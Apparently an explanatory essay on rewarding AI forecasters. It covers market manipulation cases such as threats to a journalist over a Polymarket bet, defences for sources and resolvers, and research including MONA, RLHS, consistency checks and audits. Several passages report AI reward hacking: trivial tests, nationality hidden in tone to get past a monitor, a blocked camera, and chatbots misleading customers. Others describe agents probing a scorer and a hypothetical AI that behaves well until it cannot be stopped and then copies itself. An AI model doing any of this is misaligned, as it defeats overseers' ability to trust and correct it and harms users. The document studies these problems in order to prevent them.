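In March 2026, bettors tried to change a source by threatening the journalist who wrote it. Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for *The Times of Israel*, had reported that an Iranian missile hit open ground near Beit Shemesh on 10 March. Polymarket users had bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Missiles that Israel intercepted did not count, so his report favoured those who had bet yes.

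*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes what followed. Strangers emailed Fabian to ask for a correction, saying that only fragments had fallen. Someone circulated a forged email in which he appeared to agree. Another journalist's acquaintance offered that journalist a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian to make the correction. Finally, a man who claimed he stood to lose $900,000 threatened Fabian's life and sent him details about his family.

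Fabian left the report unchanged and went to the police, who opened an investigation. Polymarket banned the accounts involved. By mid-March the market had resolved to yes twice, but Protos' *Polymarket users try manipulate Israeli journalist with death threats, report* described it as still awaiting a final vote.

When users dispute a result, Polymarket's resolver has people who hold a particular cryptocurrency token vote on what happened. The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) found that about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March, and that bettors wagered another $7 million during the dispute. Whatever hit the ground had already landed by then, so the later bettors were in effect betting on how the token-holders would vote.

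In June 2026, users disputed a market on a "permanent" peace deal between the United States and Iran. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* reported that critics pointed out the agreement contained a 60-day ceasefire and left the main issues open. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem* describes concerns that a small group of token holders could sway the results of very large markets. A person who held both tokens and a bet could vote for their own payout. Vague wording makes this easier because a self-interested vote then looks like an honest reading of the contract.

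### How far the evidence goes

These cases show that people can change outcomes and records with little effort, but not how often they try or succeed. Newspapers don't report tampering that nobody notices, or most failed attempts. The cases also provide little evidence about long horizons, because none of them needed years of preparation. Armstrong spoke at the end of the call, the map changed just before its deadline, and the threats to Fabian came after the event.

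The evidence is better on how easily traders can move prices. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers made trades that randomly pushed prices up or down in 817 markets. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more trading or an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate. If a trainer rewards a model for matching market prices, a model that could trade might earn the reward by moving the price to its forecast, even though this wouldn't change the event.

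Some suspicious profits come from inside knowledge rather than from interfering with the outcome. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer who had allegedly made $1.2 million by betting on the company's search rankings after looking at its internal data (KIOS's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026)). Prosecutors also charged a soldier over bets on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an operation he had helped carry out, according to ABC News' *DOJ arrests soldier who made $400,000 betting on Maduro's removal* (2026). A model that both acts and forecasts is in the soldier's position. If it schedules repairs and also forecasts which brackets the firm will replace this month, it can get a perfect score by consulting its own plans. Even if it doesn't change any repairs to suit its forecasts, the score doesn't measure how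 well it understands metal.

### Training questions of the same kind

FutureWorld, the system that trains forecasters on the next day's events, uses questions much like those in these markets. One training question was about the highest temperature in Dallas. Its separate benchmark includes a question about what Google will say on its next earnings call, with options such as "Banana", "Dividend" and "CAPTCHA". Other benchmark questions, such as whether Donald Trump will visit North Korea, would be much harder to influence.

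The models that Han and colleagues trained could search the web but could not act on the world, so they could not earn a reward by warming a thermometer or persuading an executive to say a particular word. Their forecasts improved without such interference. The experiment does not test what would happen if the same reward went to a model that could send emails, spend money or edit files.

More capable agents have shown an interest in how people score them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

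Somebody else's manipulation can also mislead a model. Han and colleagues did not stop their models from reading prediction-market sites during searches. If a trader has pushed up a price, a model that relies on it will give a worse forecast, although the mistake will be penalised once the true outcome is known.

### Protecting the source

The simplest protection against a false record is to consult several sources. Suppose somebody who wants to corrupt a source succeeds 10% of the time, and the firm accepts whatever at least two of three sources report. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of corrupting the result falls to:

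3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

In Paris, a rule that compared the airport's reading with those from nearby stations would have caught the spike. But sources that look separate may have a common origin. An Indian news site had already cited a report of the Beit Shemesh strike when one of the bettors wrote to Fabian. If ten newspapers repeat one correspondent's report, someone only has to corrupt the correspondent to corrupt all ten. Requiring sources to agree also leaves more claims unresolved, and those claims may differ from the ones that are resolved.

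Waiting a little longer after the deadline also helps. The false advance on the Ukrainian map was gone by the next morning, so a resolver that waited a day would have seen the corrected version. The Institute for the Study of War now puts a note on the map while its staff are changing it and another when the day's version is final. A firm training a model can wait, since it has no winners demanding payment. If it discovers the tampering only after updating the model, it has to go back to an earlier copy and repeat the training without the false result.

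Neither precaution helps when somebody changes the event itself. Every independent recording of the Coinbase call contains the same words, and still will a year later.

### Protecting the resolver

A resolver that never sees the forecast, like the one in *Future-as-Label*, can't favour it. But this protection is incomplete if the forecasting model can change what the resolver reads. The forged email in Fabian's case could have misled an honest judge who didn't know which side the forger had bet on. A language model acting as resolver might also follow instructions hidden in a web page.

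The firm can reduce this risk by choosing the source before the model makes its forecast and giving the model no way to write to that source. For the brackets, the inspector could send signed findings straight to the resolver, bypassing the maintenance files. The inspector should not know the forecast, and neither the inspector nor the resolver should gain from a particular answer. These steps protect the findings as they pass from the inspector to the reward, but they don't prevent interference with the bracket itself.

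### Keeping outcomes out of reach

The firm could protect the event by excluding claims about anything the model can affect, but those claims are hard to identify. A model can't change the weather in Dallas, but it might pay someone to tamper with the thermometer that records it. A claim is therefore safe only if the model can't affect any of the three targets, and a claim that was safe for last year's model may not be safe for one that can hire people.

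Exclusion also removes some of the most useful training data. Questions about daily temperatures and words on earnings calls are convenient because they are plentiful and resolve quickly, but a firm most wants reliable forecasts about the consequences of its own decisions. Those are the events that an AI system working for the firm is most likely to influence.

The firm could keep such claims and separate the system that predicts from the one that acts. The forecaster would read reports but have no access to the pumps, the files or the company's money. A different system would run the pumps, without being rewarded for the forecaster's accuracy. The forecaster could influence a bracket only through its forecast, which is a narrower problem. However, the firm would lose forecasts from the system that runs the pumps, which has the most information about its own plans for them.

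The separation also fails if the two systems can communicate freely and the one running the pumps is willing to help. Similarly, in Fabian's case, a bettor who could not change the article tried to recruit a journalist who might persuade its author. Two copies of one model might cooperate more readily than two strangers, so the firm has to control what passes between them. It also has to be careful about how it rewards the system that runs the pumps, because a system whose reward depends on the same inspection has its own reason to tamper with the record, even if it has never seen a forecast. The firm could instead reward that system for actions that an overseer approves before anyone knows the outcome.

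## Judging the reasoning before the outcome is known

In process supervision, an overseer judges a model's reasoning, or each step it takes, at the time and rewards the model on that basis. In the bracket example, the engineer reads the model's argument, checks how well the evidence supports the stated probability, and gives a reward that afternoon, which the inspection two years later doesn't change.

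Judging the reasoning before the outcome is known is attractive because it is faster and because a single outcome is weak evidence of how well anyone reasoned. Suppose a firm fits two brackets. The argument for the first relies on tests in salt water, and brackets backed by arguments this sound survive 90% of the time. The argument for the second misreads the units in a table, and brackets backed by arguments this careless survive 60% of the time.

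| Bracket with the sound argument | Bracket with the careless argument | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Survives | Survives | 54% |
| Survives | Cracks | 36% |
| Cracks | Survives | 6% |
| Cracks | Cracks | 4% |

The inspections favour the better argument only 36% of the time, and 6% of the time they favour the worse one.

### Outcome bias

People who know how a decision turned out find it hard to judge the decision fairly. Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) reports five studies in which undergraduates read about other people's decisions and their results. In one case, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician went ahead. Even counting the deaths, the operation adds nearly four years of life on average, so the decision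 was reasonable whether or not he survived. The students rated the decision higher when the patient lived than when he died.

In another case, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to +30, the students rated his decision 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

The first of the five studies had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it online with 692 people and found the bias again, even among those who said that outcomes should not count. The gap between ratings after good and bad outcomes was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because each student in 1988 rated both versions of a case and may have tried to be consistent, while each person in the repeat saw only one. Senior medical staff show less of this bias, though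 this may be because they are less willing to revise a first opinion.

The engineer should therefore grade an argument before she learns what the inspector found, but she should still take the finding into account afterward. Baron and Hershey's students had all the relevant information that the decision-maker had, so they could learn nothing new about the decision from the outcome. The engineer knows less than the model, so she can learn something from the finding. If she can't tell whether an argument is sound or careless and thinks the two equally likely, a survival should raise her confidence that it was sound from 50% to 60%, and a crack should lower it to 20%.

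### Ought's argument for supervising process

The research organisation Ought (2022) made a general case for judging AI systems by their reasoning in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. It points out that people often trust a result because of how it was produced, without having seen similar attempts succeed. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding it. Archaeologists date the oldest stone tools by reasoning about the sediment around them, though nobody will ever observe the true date.

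To train a model like this, developers have to break a long task into short ones that make sense on their own. Ought's example is a person deciding whether to take iron supplements. A system would search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard those with a high risk of bias, and summarise the rest. A person can show the system how to do each part or grade its attempt without waiting to see whether the supplements helped. For the bracket, the parts might be estimating the load on the mount, estimating how fast cracks grow in salt water, and calculating a probability from the two.

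Ought gives two reasons to prefer this approach. The first is that if developers train AI only on outcomes, it will improve fastest at tasks whose outcomes are easy to collect, such as keeping people watching videos, persuading them in a short conversation or designing toxic molecules. Ought thinks society needs more help with tasks whose outcomes are difficult or impossible to collect, such as predicting the effects of a vaccine over several decades or answering most policy questions.

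The second reason is safety, and the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People can't write down everything they want in the long run. For example, nobody can specify "no side effects that we would object to if we understood them".
2. Developers therefore train on substitute measures, which don't fully separate results that are good from results that look good.
3. As AI systems become more capable, they get better at finding whatever raises the measured score.
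4. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is easier than doing the job, a capable system will eventually do that instead.
5. A system whose parts each have a role that people understand, and whose developers train each part only to fill that role, may avoid this.

The fourth step is easy to believe, given the bettors who threatened a journalist and apparently heated a thermometer. The fifth is harder to establish because it assumes that the task divides neatly into parts and that the overseer can judge every one. If an argument has ten steps and each has a 5% chance of containing an error that the engineer misses, the engineer has about a 40% chance of missing at least one error.

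The approach has worked in mathematics, where a reader can often check a step without knowing how the proof ends. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a scoring model trained on judgements of individual steps was much more reliable than one trained on final answers. OpenAI added that nobody knew how far this result would apply to other subjects. An estimate of crack growth in an untested alloy is much less like a step in a proof than it may appear in writing.

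Ought also acknowledges that developers have a strong incentive to train on outcomes. They can almost always improve a system on some measure by adjusting all its parts together, but afterwards the parts no longer do what their names suggest. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end performed much better than the more structured systems they replaced.

### When good steps add up to a bad plan

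Scoring each step isn't enough if the training algorithm adds up the scores over the whole attempt. Suppose a model first chooses where on the bracket an inspector will look, and later gets another reward if the inspector finds no crack. The engineer somewhat prefers checking the weld to checking the flat face, but she doesn't know that cracks nearly always start at the weld and almost never on the flat face.

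| Where the inspector looks | Engineer's approval | Expected reward from the inspection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weld | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| The flat face | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.69 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the total reward, so it teaches the model to choose the flat face. The engineer's approval of each step reduces the advantage of the trick but doesn't remove it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose rewarding each action only for what the overseer thinks of it at the time. They work at Google DeepMind, and the name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. *Thoughts on process based supervision* treats it as a newer name for the idea that Ought described. If rₜ is the reward at step t and Aₜ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task, the two methods choose the action at step t to maximise:

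ordinary training: rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …
MONA: rₜ + Aₜ

The model still learns to plan ahead, because the overseer looks ahead when she sets Aₜ. In the inspection example, choosing the weld earns 0.90 and choosing the flat face earns 0.70, so MONA trains the model to choose the weld. The engineer doesn't have to discover the trick, as long as she doesn't rate the flat face above the weld.

Farquhar and colleagues call the flat-face trick multi-step reward hacking, in which a model needs at least two steps working together to earn a high reward for something its designers wouldn't want. MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking, where one bad action looks good by itself, so a model can still earn approval by flattering the engineer or making a weak argument sound convincing. Using diagrams of cause and effect, the researchers show that a model trained with MONA keeps an incentive to influence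 the approval of its current action but none to influence later rewards.

### What the MONA experiments found

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small settings, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

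In the second setting, the same model assessed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any hint of it, and then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicant's finances indicated the right answer only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English, which the monitor rarely flagged. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply, confirming that it was using nationality. The same change made no difference to the MONA model, which scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

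The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide what it was doing. In one run, they accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the model still encoded nationality in its tone.

The third setting was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The program was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the camera would then end the game. The program could score with both boxes if it first pushed one in front of the camera. A program trained with MONA didn't learn to do this. As the researchers let training take more future steps into account, the program became more likely to block the camera.

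These results show that the method can work, but the researchers designed the settings to contain a trick that ordinary training would find. They also told the programming model that it was a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve. A further setting, in which two models bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because there was no sustained collusion for MONA to prevent. The models sometimes explored ways of colluding but never settled on one, even with ordinary training.

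In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues stopped using the overseer's opinion to reward each rewritten loan application. Instead, they had a fixed copy of the model read the application and decide on the loan, and they rewarded the rewriting according to whether that decision was right. The hidden signals about nationality came back, although the model being trained no longer made the final decision. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and never on what happened when somebody carried it out. They would let the overseer consult a prediction market before deciding, but traders might notice a trick that she had missed and bid up the price because the trick would work.

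### What MONA costs

A model trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. This is an advantage when the extra reward comes from cheating, but the model can also miss a good strategy that nobody understands. The researchers give the example of a move the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would have marked it down, so MONA would probably never have taught it.

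The model can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward that an expert could expect to collect by taking over from that point. The model then chooses the action with the highest value of:

reward now + the expert's expected reward from here on

The model can always do what the expert would have done, so it does at least as well as the expert, and better whenever it finds a better action. This guarantee depends on accurate estimates of what the expert could achieve, and it applies only to measured reward.

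Good estimates are hard to learn. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) returned to the grid with the two boxes. In results released by the original team, the program blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training. With MONA, it never blocked the camera and did the job as intended 99.9% of the time. A formula supplied perfect approval in those results. The follow-up also tried using a trained model as the overseer that gives approval. In the best of these runs, the program never cheated but did the job only 11.9% of the time. These were small pilot runs, and longer training might help, but an overseer for offshore pumps will probably be harder to train than one for this simple game.

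Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. They propose it for when developers can no longer do so.

### The case for learning from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) say they think human prejudgement, in which experts rate an action without seeing its consequences, holds AI back. They argue that a model trained this way can't discover strategies that the experts undervalue, so its performance meets "an impenetrable ceiling". A model trained on experts' answers from 1,000 years ago might have explained physical problems by appeal to gods. People got past such ideas by making predictions, running experiments and seeing what happened, and Silver and Sutton expect AI systems to need to do the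 same.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes grounded rewards, which come from the effects of an action. A health assistant's reward might depend on the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor's on exam results. People can still supply a grounded reward, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it was tasty. An expert who rates the recipe is judging the cake before anyone has tasted it, so that rating is not grounded.

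Silver and Sutton's best evidence comes from systems that have already learned this way. AlphaProof, a program for proving theorems, started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by trial and error. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go. But proofs and games of Go can be checked exactly and almost immediately, while two-year claims about brackets cannot. Silver and Sutton note that a new drug still needs lengthy trials, and suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

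The ceiling may also be less strict than they suggest, since people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have come up with. An engineer who would never have thought of a particular alloy may still follow the argument for it. The ceiling does apply to strategies that nobody can follow even with an explanation, such as the design for a particle accelerator in Christiano's example.

Silver and Sutton know that a single measure such as heart rate is a poor goal. In their proposal, a neural network combines many measures according to what the user has asked for, and the combination is then adjusted according to how satisfied the user is. If a system began to pursue something harmful, people would show concern and the reward would change. They admit that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and that systems acting alone over long periods leave people fewer chances to step in.

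### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning systems, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that learning from experience will produce very capable AI, but objects that no known reward of this kind would make such an AI care about people.

A system rewarded for the steps recorded on a user's fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the system a reason to pressure or manipulate the user into expressing satisfaction. Byrnes argues that a clever method of choosing among combinations of measures doesn't help if every available combination rewards something dangerous.

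He accepts that developers can fix such problems today by switching the system off, changing the reward and trying again. This stops working once a system plans well enough to expect the correction and behave well until it can no longer be stopped. A second problem remains even if the reward is right. The kind of system he has in mind chooses plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which may be wrong about a plan unlike any it has tried. The real reward corrects the estimate only after the system has acted, which is too late if the plan was for the system to copy itself to somebody else's computers.

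Byrnes also notes that the MONA paper, by Silver's colleagues at Google DeepMind, treats effective strategies that humans don't understand as a danger, while Silver and Sutton treat them as the goal. He thinks both groups are describing the same ability. He finds MONA too limiting and agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most capable systems will probably need long-term goals, though he regrets this.

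His examples don't prove that every possible reward fails, and he says a solution probably exists. His more alarming predictions concern future systems that learn mainly by reinforcement, since he thinks today's language models behave fairly well because they learned from human writing. But his objection to correcting the reward as problems appear is especially strong when outcomes take a long time to arrive. If claims take two years to resolve, the firm would train on a faulty reward for two years before discovering the fault. A forecaster that can't act couldn't carry out most of the tricks he describes, although it could still gain by publishing forecasts that change events.

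### Checking forecasts against each other

A consistency check can reveal some mistakes in a forecast without an outcome or an expert's opinion. It tests whether a model's answers contradict each other, as in the checks on OpenForecaster's predictions for 2028. A program can run it within seconds, however distant the event.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) measures a contradiction by how much money a trader could make from it. It treats the model's probabilities as prices in a market run by a program. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ receives ln(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't. If the amount is negative, the trader pays.

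In the earlier example, the model gives a bracket a 70% chance of surviving and a 50% chance of cracking. The trader does best by lowering the price of survival from 0.70 to 0.604 and the price of a crack from 0.50 to 0.396, so that the two prices add up to 1.

| Result | From the survival price | From the crack price | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bracket survives | −14.7 cents | +19.0 cents | 4.3 cents |
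| The bracket cracks | +27.7 cents | −23.4 cents | 4.3 cents |

The trader makes 4.3 cents whatever happens. Traders call this arbitrage, and Paleka and colleagues use the guaranteed profit as the score for the contradiction. They count a profit of at least one cent as a failed check. Answers of 50% and 60% to opposite questions would give about that much. The measure is stricter near 0 and 100%, which suits a firm that cares about rare failures. Answers of 89% for survival and 1% for a crack also add up to ten points more or less than 100%, but they give a profit of 5.7 cents.

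The researchers used ten kinds of check. A more demanding one involves conditional forecasts. If a model gives a severe storm a 40% chance, and the bracket a 50% chance of cracking if the storm comes, it should give a 20% chance of both happening.

They then compared about a dozen forecasters, built from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, on questions that resolved between May and August 2024. The more consistent forecasters generally had better Brier scores. The correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.85 on questions from forecasting websites, using a statistical measure of inconsistency, and 0.49 on questions written from news articles, using the trading measure. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in accuracy associated with consistency, about 72% in the first case and 24% in the second. For some checks on conditional forecasts,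 the correlation was above 0.9. The researchers left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, because including them would have inflated the correlation.

The comparison has few independent data points, since several of the forecasters were the same model with different instructions. A more capable model is also likely to be better at both logic and forecasting, so the correlation doesn't imply that making a model more consistent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this by building a forecaster that asks itself related questions and adjusts its answers until a trader could no longer profit from inconsistencies between them. It became more consistent on the checks they had used for the adjustment, but not on other checks, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

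A model with no forecasting skill can still pass many checks. If it answers 50% to every question, like the models that Levy trained on real outcomes, its answers to opposite questions always add up to 100%. But it fails the storm check, which requires half of 50%, or 25%, where the model answers 50%. This may be one reason why checks on conditional forecasts track accuracy so well.

A model whose probabilities are consistent but wrong passes even the storm check. Suppose it gives each bracket a 1% chance of cracking in any year, when the real figure is 10%. It reports 1% for the first year, 1% for the second if the bracket survives the first, and 1.99% for the two years together. These answers are consistent, so a trader can't make a guaranteed profit from them, even though the real two-year figure is 19%. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028,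 and until then a model with this kind of error could get full marks.

### Shared errors and lucky ones

A human judge can catch some mistakes that consistency checks miss, because she can compare an argument with what she knows about metal. But she will approve a mistaken argument if she would have made the same mistake herself. Suppose the model makes 1,000 claims that a bracket will survive and, as before, brackets survive 90% of the time when the argument is sound and 60% when it isn't.

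| Argument | Claims | Engineer approves | Bracket survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 600 | 600 | 540 |
| Contains an error the engineer notices | 200 | 0 | 120 |
| Contains an error the engineer shares | 200 | 200 | 120 |

For individual claims, her judgement is a more accurate guide to whether the argument is sound than the outcome is. She makes 200 mistakes, all of them approvals of flawed arguments. Rewarding claims by outcome leads to 300 mistakes, because it rewards 240 flawed arguments whose claims happened to be true and fails to reward 60 sound ones whose claims turned out false.

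Over many claims, training on outcomes gradually teaches the model to avoid both errors, because a sound argument is rewarded 90% of the time and either kind of flawed argument only 60% of the time. If the reward comes from the engineer's approval instead, sound arguments and arguments that share her error earn the same reward. More claims won't correct this, and if the shared error makes an argument more appealing to her, training will make that error more common. A debate between two models might show her the error, provided one of them can explain it in terms she accepts.

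Checking outcomes also fails to catch reasoning errors that never affect the result. Suppose the model predicts that the firm's brackets won't crack because they contain chromium, when the real reason is that they are thick. As long as every chromium bracket the firm buys is also thick, the model's probabilities will be right and it will earn full reward. Inspections won't reveal the mistake until the firm orders a thin chromium bracket, but a metallurgist who read the argument could point it out the same day.

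## Combining early judgement with late outcomes

The engineer can reward an argument today, but she will also reward any error she shares with the model. Inspections can expose such errors, but only after two years. A firm can use both by having a judge give the everyday rewards and correcting the judge when outcomes are known. The judge might be the engineer, a debate or another AI model.

### Showing the judge a simulated outcome

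Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and training makes the preferred ones more likely. People usually rate an answer right after reading it. For example, a customer who wants an 8K television will be pleased when a shop's chatbot says one is in stock, and will rate the answer highly. If the claim is false, the customer finds out at home, after the rating has already been used to reward it.

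Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing the rater a consequence first, which they call hindsight simulation:

1. The chatbot advises a customer, who decides what to buy.
2. A language model simulates what happens next. For example, the television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
3. The rater considers the conversation and the simulated outcome together, then rates the service.
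4. The training algorithm uses these ratings to reward the chatbot.

An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. The simulator doesn't need to read the conversation, so nothing the chatbot says can change the outcome it predicts for a given purchase. A poor simulator makes the reward less accurate but doesn't give the chatbot a reason to exaggerate.

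The simulation has to stop at some month N. If each month counts γ times as much as the one before, ignoring later months changes the comparison between two chatbots by at most a fraction γᴺ⁺¹ of the largest possible difference. With γ = 0.9 and N = 24, that is about 7%. This limit doesn't cover mistakes about the simulated months.

### What happened when people used the chatbots

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly in an imaginary shop. The chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without the required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best score was 1.

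When trained with PPO on immediate ratings, the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B learned to please simulated customers while harming them. Its average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average score was −0.71. With hindsight simulation, the rating fell to 0.41 and the score rose to 0.18. Immediate ratings did less harm under a method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons, where the score was −0.51. PPO keeps generating new answers and reinforcing the highly rated ones, which gives it more chances to find misleading answers that people like.

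The researchers then had 200 people use two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why immediate ratings are a poor guide. People were about equally happy with both chatbots until they learned whether their purchases met the requirements.

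Training with hindsight simulation only on shopping conversations also made the model more truthful outside shopping. On one set of questions designed to catch invented answers, its accuracy rose from 41% to 52%, while training with immediate ratings lowered it to 38%.

However, human participants were involved only in testing the finished chatbots. The training ratings came from a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when people supply the ratings.

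### When the model supplies its own simulation

Llama-3.1-70B also simulated the outcomes in the main experiments. When Liang and colleagues instead used the chatbot's own model, Llama-2-7B, as the simulator, the customers' score after PPO training was 0.12, a little below the 0.18 with the larger simulator but far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

A weak simulator may have been good enough because the outcome depended on one simple fact, whether the product had the required feature. The researchers also collected the ratings before training the chatbot on them, so training could not make the simulator more optimistic. A firm that used the latest version of its model as the simulator would lose this protection, since training the model to earn good ratings might also change how it simulates outcomes.

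Simulating a bracket is much harder, because the result depends on how the alloy behaves in salt water, which is the point in dispute. If the model wrongly predicts that the alloy never corrodes, its simulated brackets will survive and the engineer will reward arguments containing the mistake. Hindsight simulation reduces the model's incentive to mislead her, but it can't supply information that neither of them has. The firm would still need real inspections, and it could use the results to score the simulator's stored predictions and retrain it on its errors.

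### Rubrics that predicted past outcomes

Past outcomes can also help a firm decide what to look for in an argument. UniPat AI (2026), which is developing a commercial forecasting service, describes this approach in a press release about its model EchoZ-1.0. A scoring system rewards the model's reasoning about future events without waiting for the outcomes, to avoid rewarding lucky guesses.

The scoring system uses rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for grading an argument. Machine Heart's *Echo*, an article from an AI news outlet, describes how UniPat finds them:

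1. Language models propose rubrics that grade reasoning from 1 to 5. One criterion is whether a forecast considers outside events that could trigger a change.
2. The system uses each rubric to rank a group of forecasting models by their reasoning.
3. It compares this ranking with one based on how their forecasts turned out. The second ranking uses Elo ratings, a method from chess that calculates each player's strength from wins and losses against the others.
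4. It revises the rubrics to make the two rankings agree more closely, repeating the search separately for each subject.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. UniPat says its best rubric for politics has 20 criteria, including whether the model treats the absence of an expected event as evidence and whether it distinguishes what politicians post from what they do.

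This kind of search can find rubrics that fit the past by luck. UniPat's leaderboard has 12 models, and if the search compared rankings of only that many, about one in a thousand useless rubrics would reach a correlation of around 0.8 by chance. Anyone searching through thousands of rubrics would therefore need to test the winner on forecasts that weren't used to choose it.

Even a rubric that passes this test may stop working once it is used as the reward. Good forecasters may mention missing evidence because they have thought carefully about a question, but a model trained on the rubric can learn to mention it without thinking more carefully. Han and colleagues criticise Echo for this reason, arguing that rewards based on rubrics don't fully match the real aim of accurate prediction. Their system, FutureWorld, avoids this mismatch by waiting for the outcomes, which is easy when the wait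 is only a day.

UniPat's published results are claims about its own product, EchoZ-1.0. The model came first on UniPat's own leaderboard with an Elo rating of 1034.2, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1032.2. On the usual chess scale, a two-point lead means winning about 50.3% of comparisons. According to Machine Heart, EchoZ-1.0 also had a better Brier score than human traders on 63.2% of political questions and 59.3% of forecasts more than seven days ahead. In another release, UniPat calls the same figures "alignment rates", so it is unclear what they measure.

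The company also ran five trading agents on Polymarket for a week, and four made money. If each agent had an even chance of a profit, at least four of the five would make money 19% of the time. UniPat says it has published its forecasts and their outcomes so that others can check them. But these results compare whole systems, including how they search for information, so they don't show how much the rubrics helped.

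### Auditing a random sample of verdicts

A more direct way to correct a judge is to check some of its verdicts against the outcomes. The engineer or a debate judges every argument now, and the model gets its reward immediately. Two years later, the firm picks 5% of the approved brackets at random and pays an inspector to take their pumps apart. It then retrains the judge on the verdicts that turned out to be wrong. If the judge is the engineer, the firm instead shows her the arguments that misled her.

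The firm should wait until the two years are up before choosing at random which brackets to audit, so that nobody can take special care of them. It also has to fit a few of the brackets the judge rejected, to find any that were good.

Audits can also correct the reward directly. Machine-learning researchers call training with a true reward on only some attempts semi-supervised reinforcement learning. Let J be the judge's estimate of an attempt's score and R the score based on the real outcome. The firm pays J at once, and if it later audits the attempt, it adds:

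(R − J)/0.05

For example, the model reports a 90% chance of survival, the judge estimates a score of −0.05, and the bracket cracks, making the true score −0.81. If the firm audits this bracket, the correction is −0.76/0.05 = −15.2. Averaged over the random draw, the total reward is:

−0.05 + 0.05 × (−15.2) = −0.81

The average equals the true score no matter how bad the judge is, so the model can't gain on average by misleading the judge, provided it can't affect the audit or the outcome. But a correction of −15.2 on one attempt in twenty makes training very noisy. A better judge reduces this noise because it makes R − J smaller.

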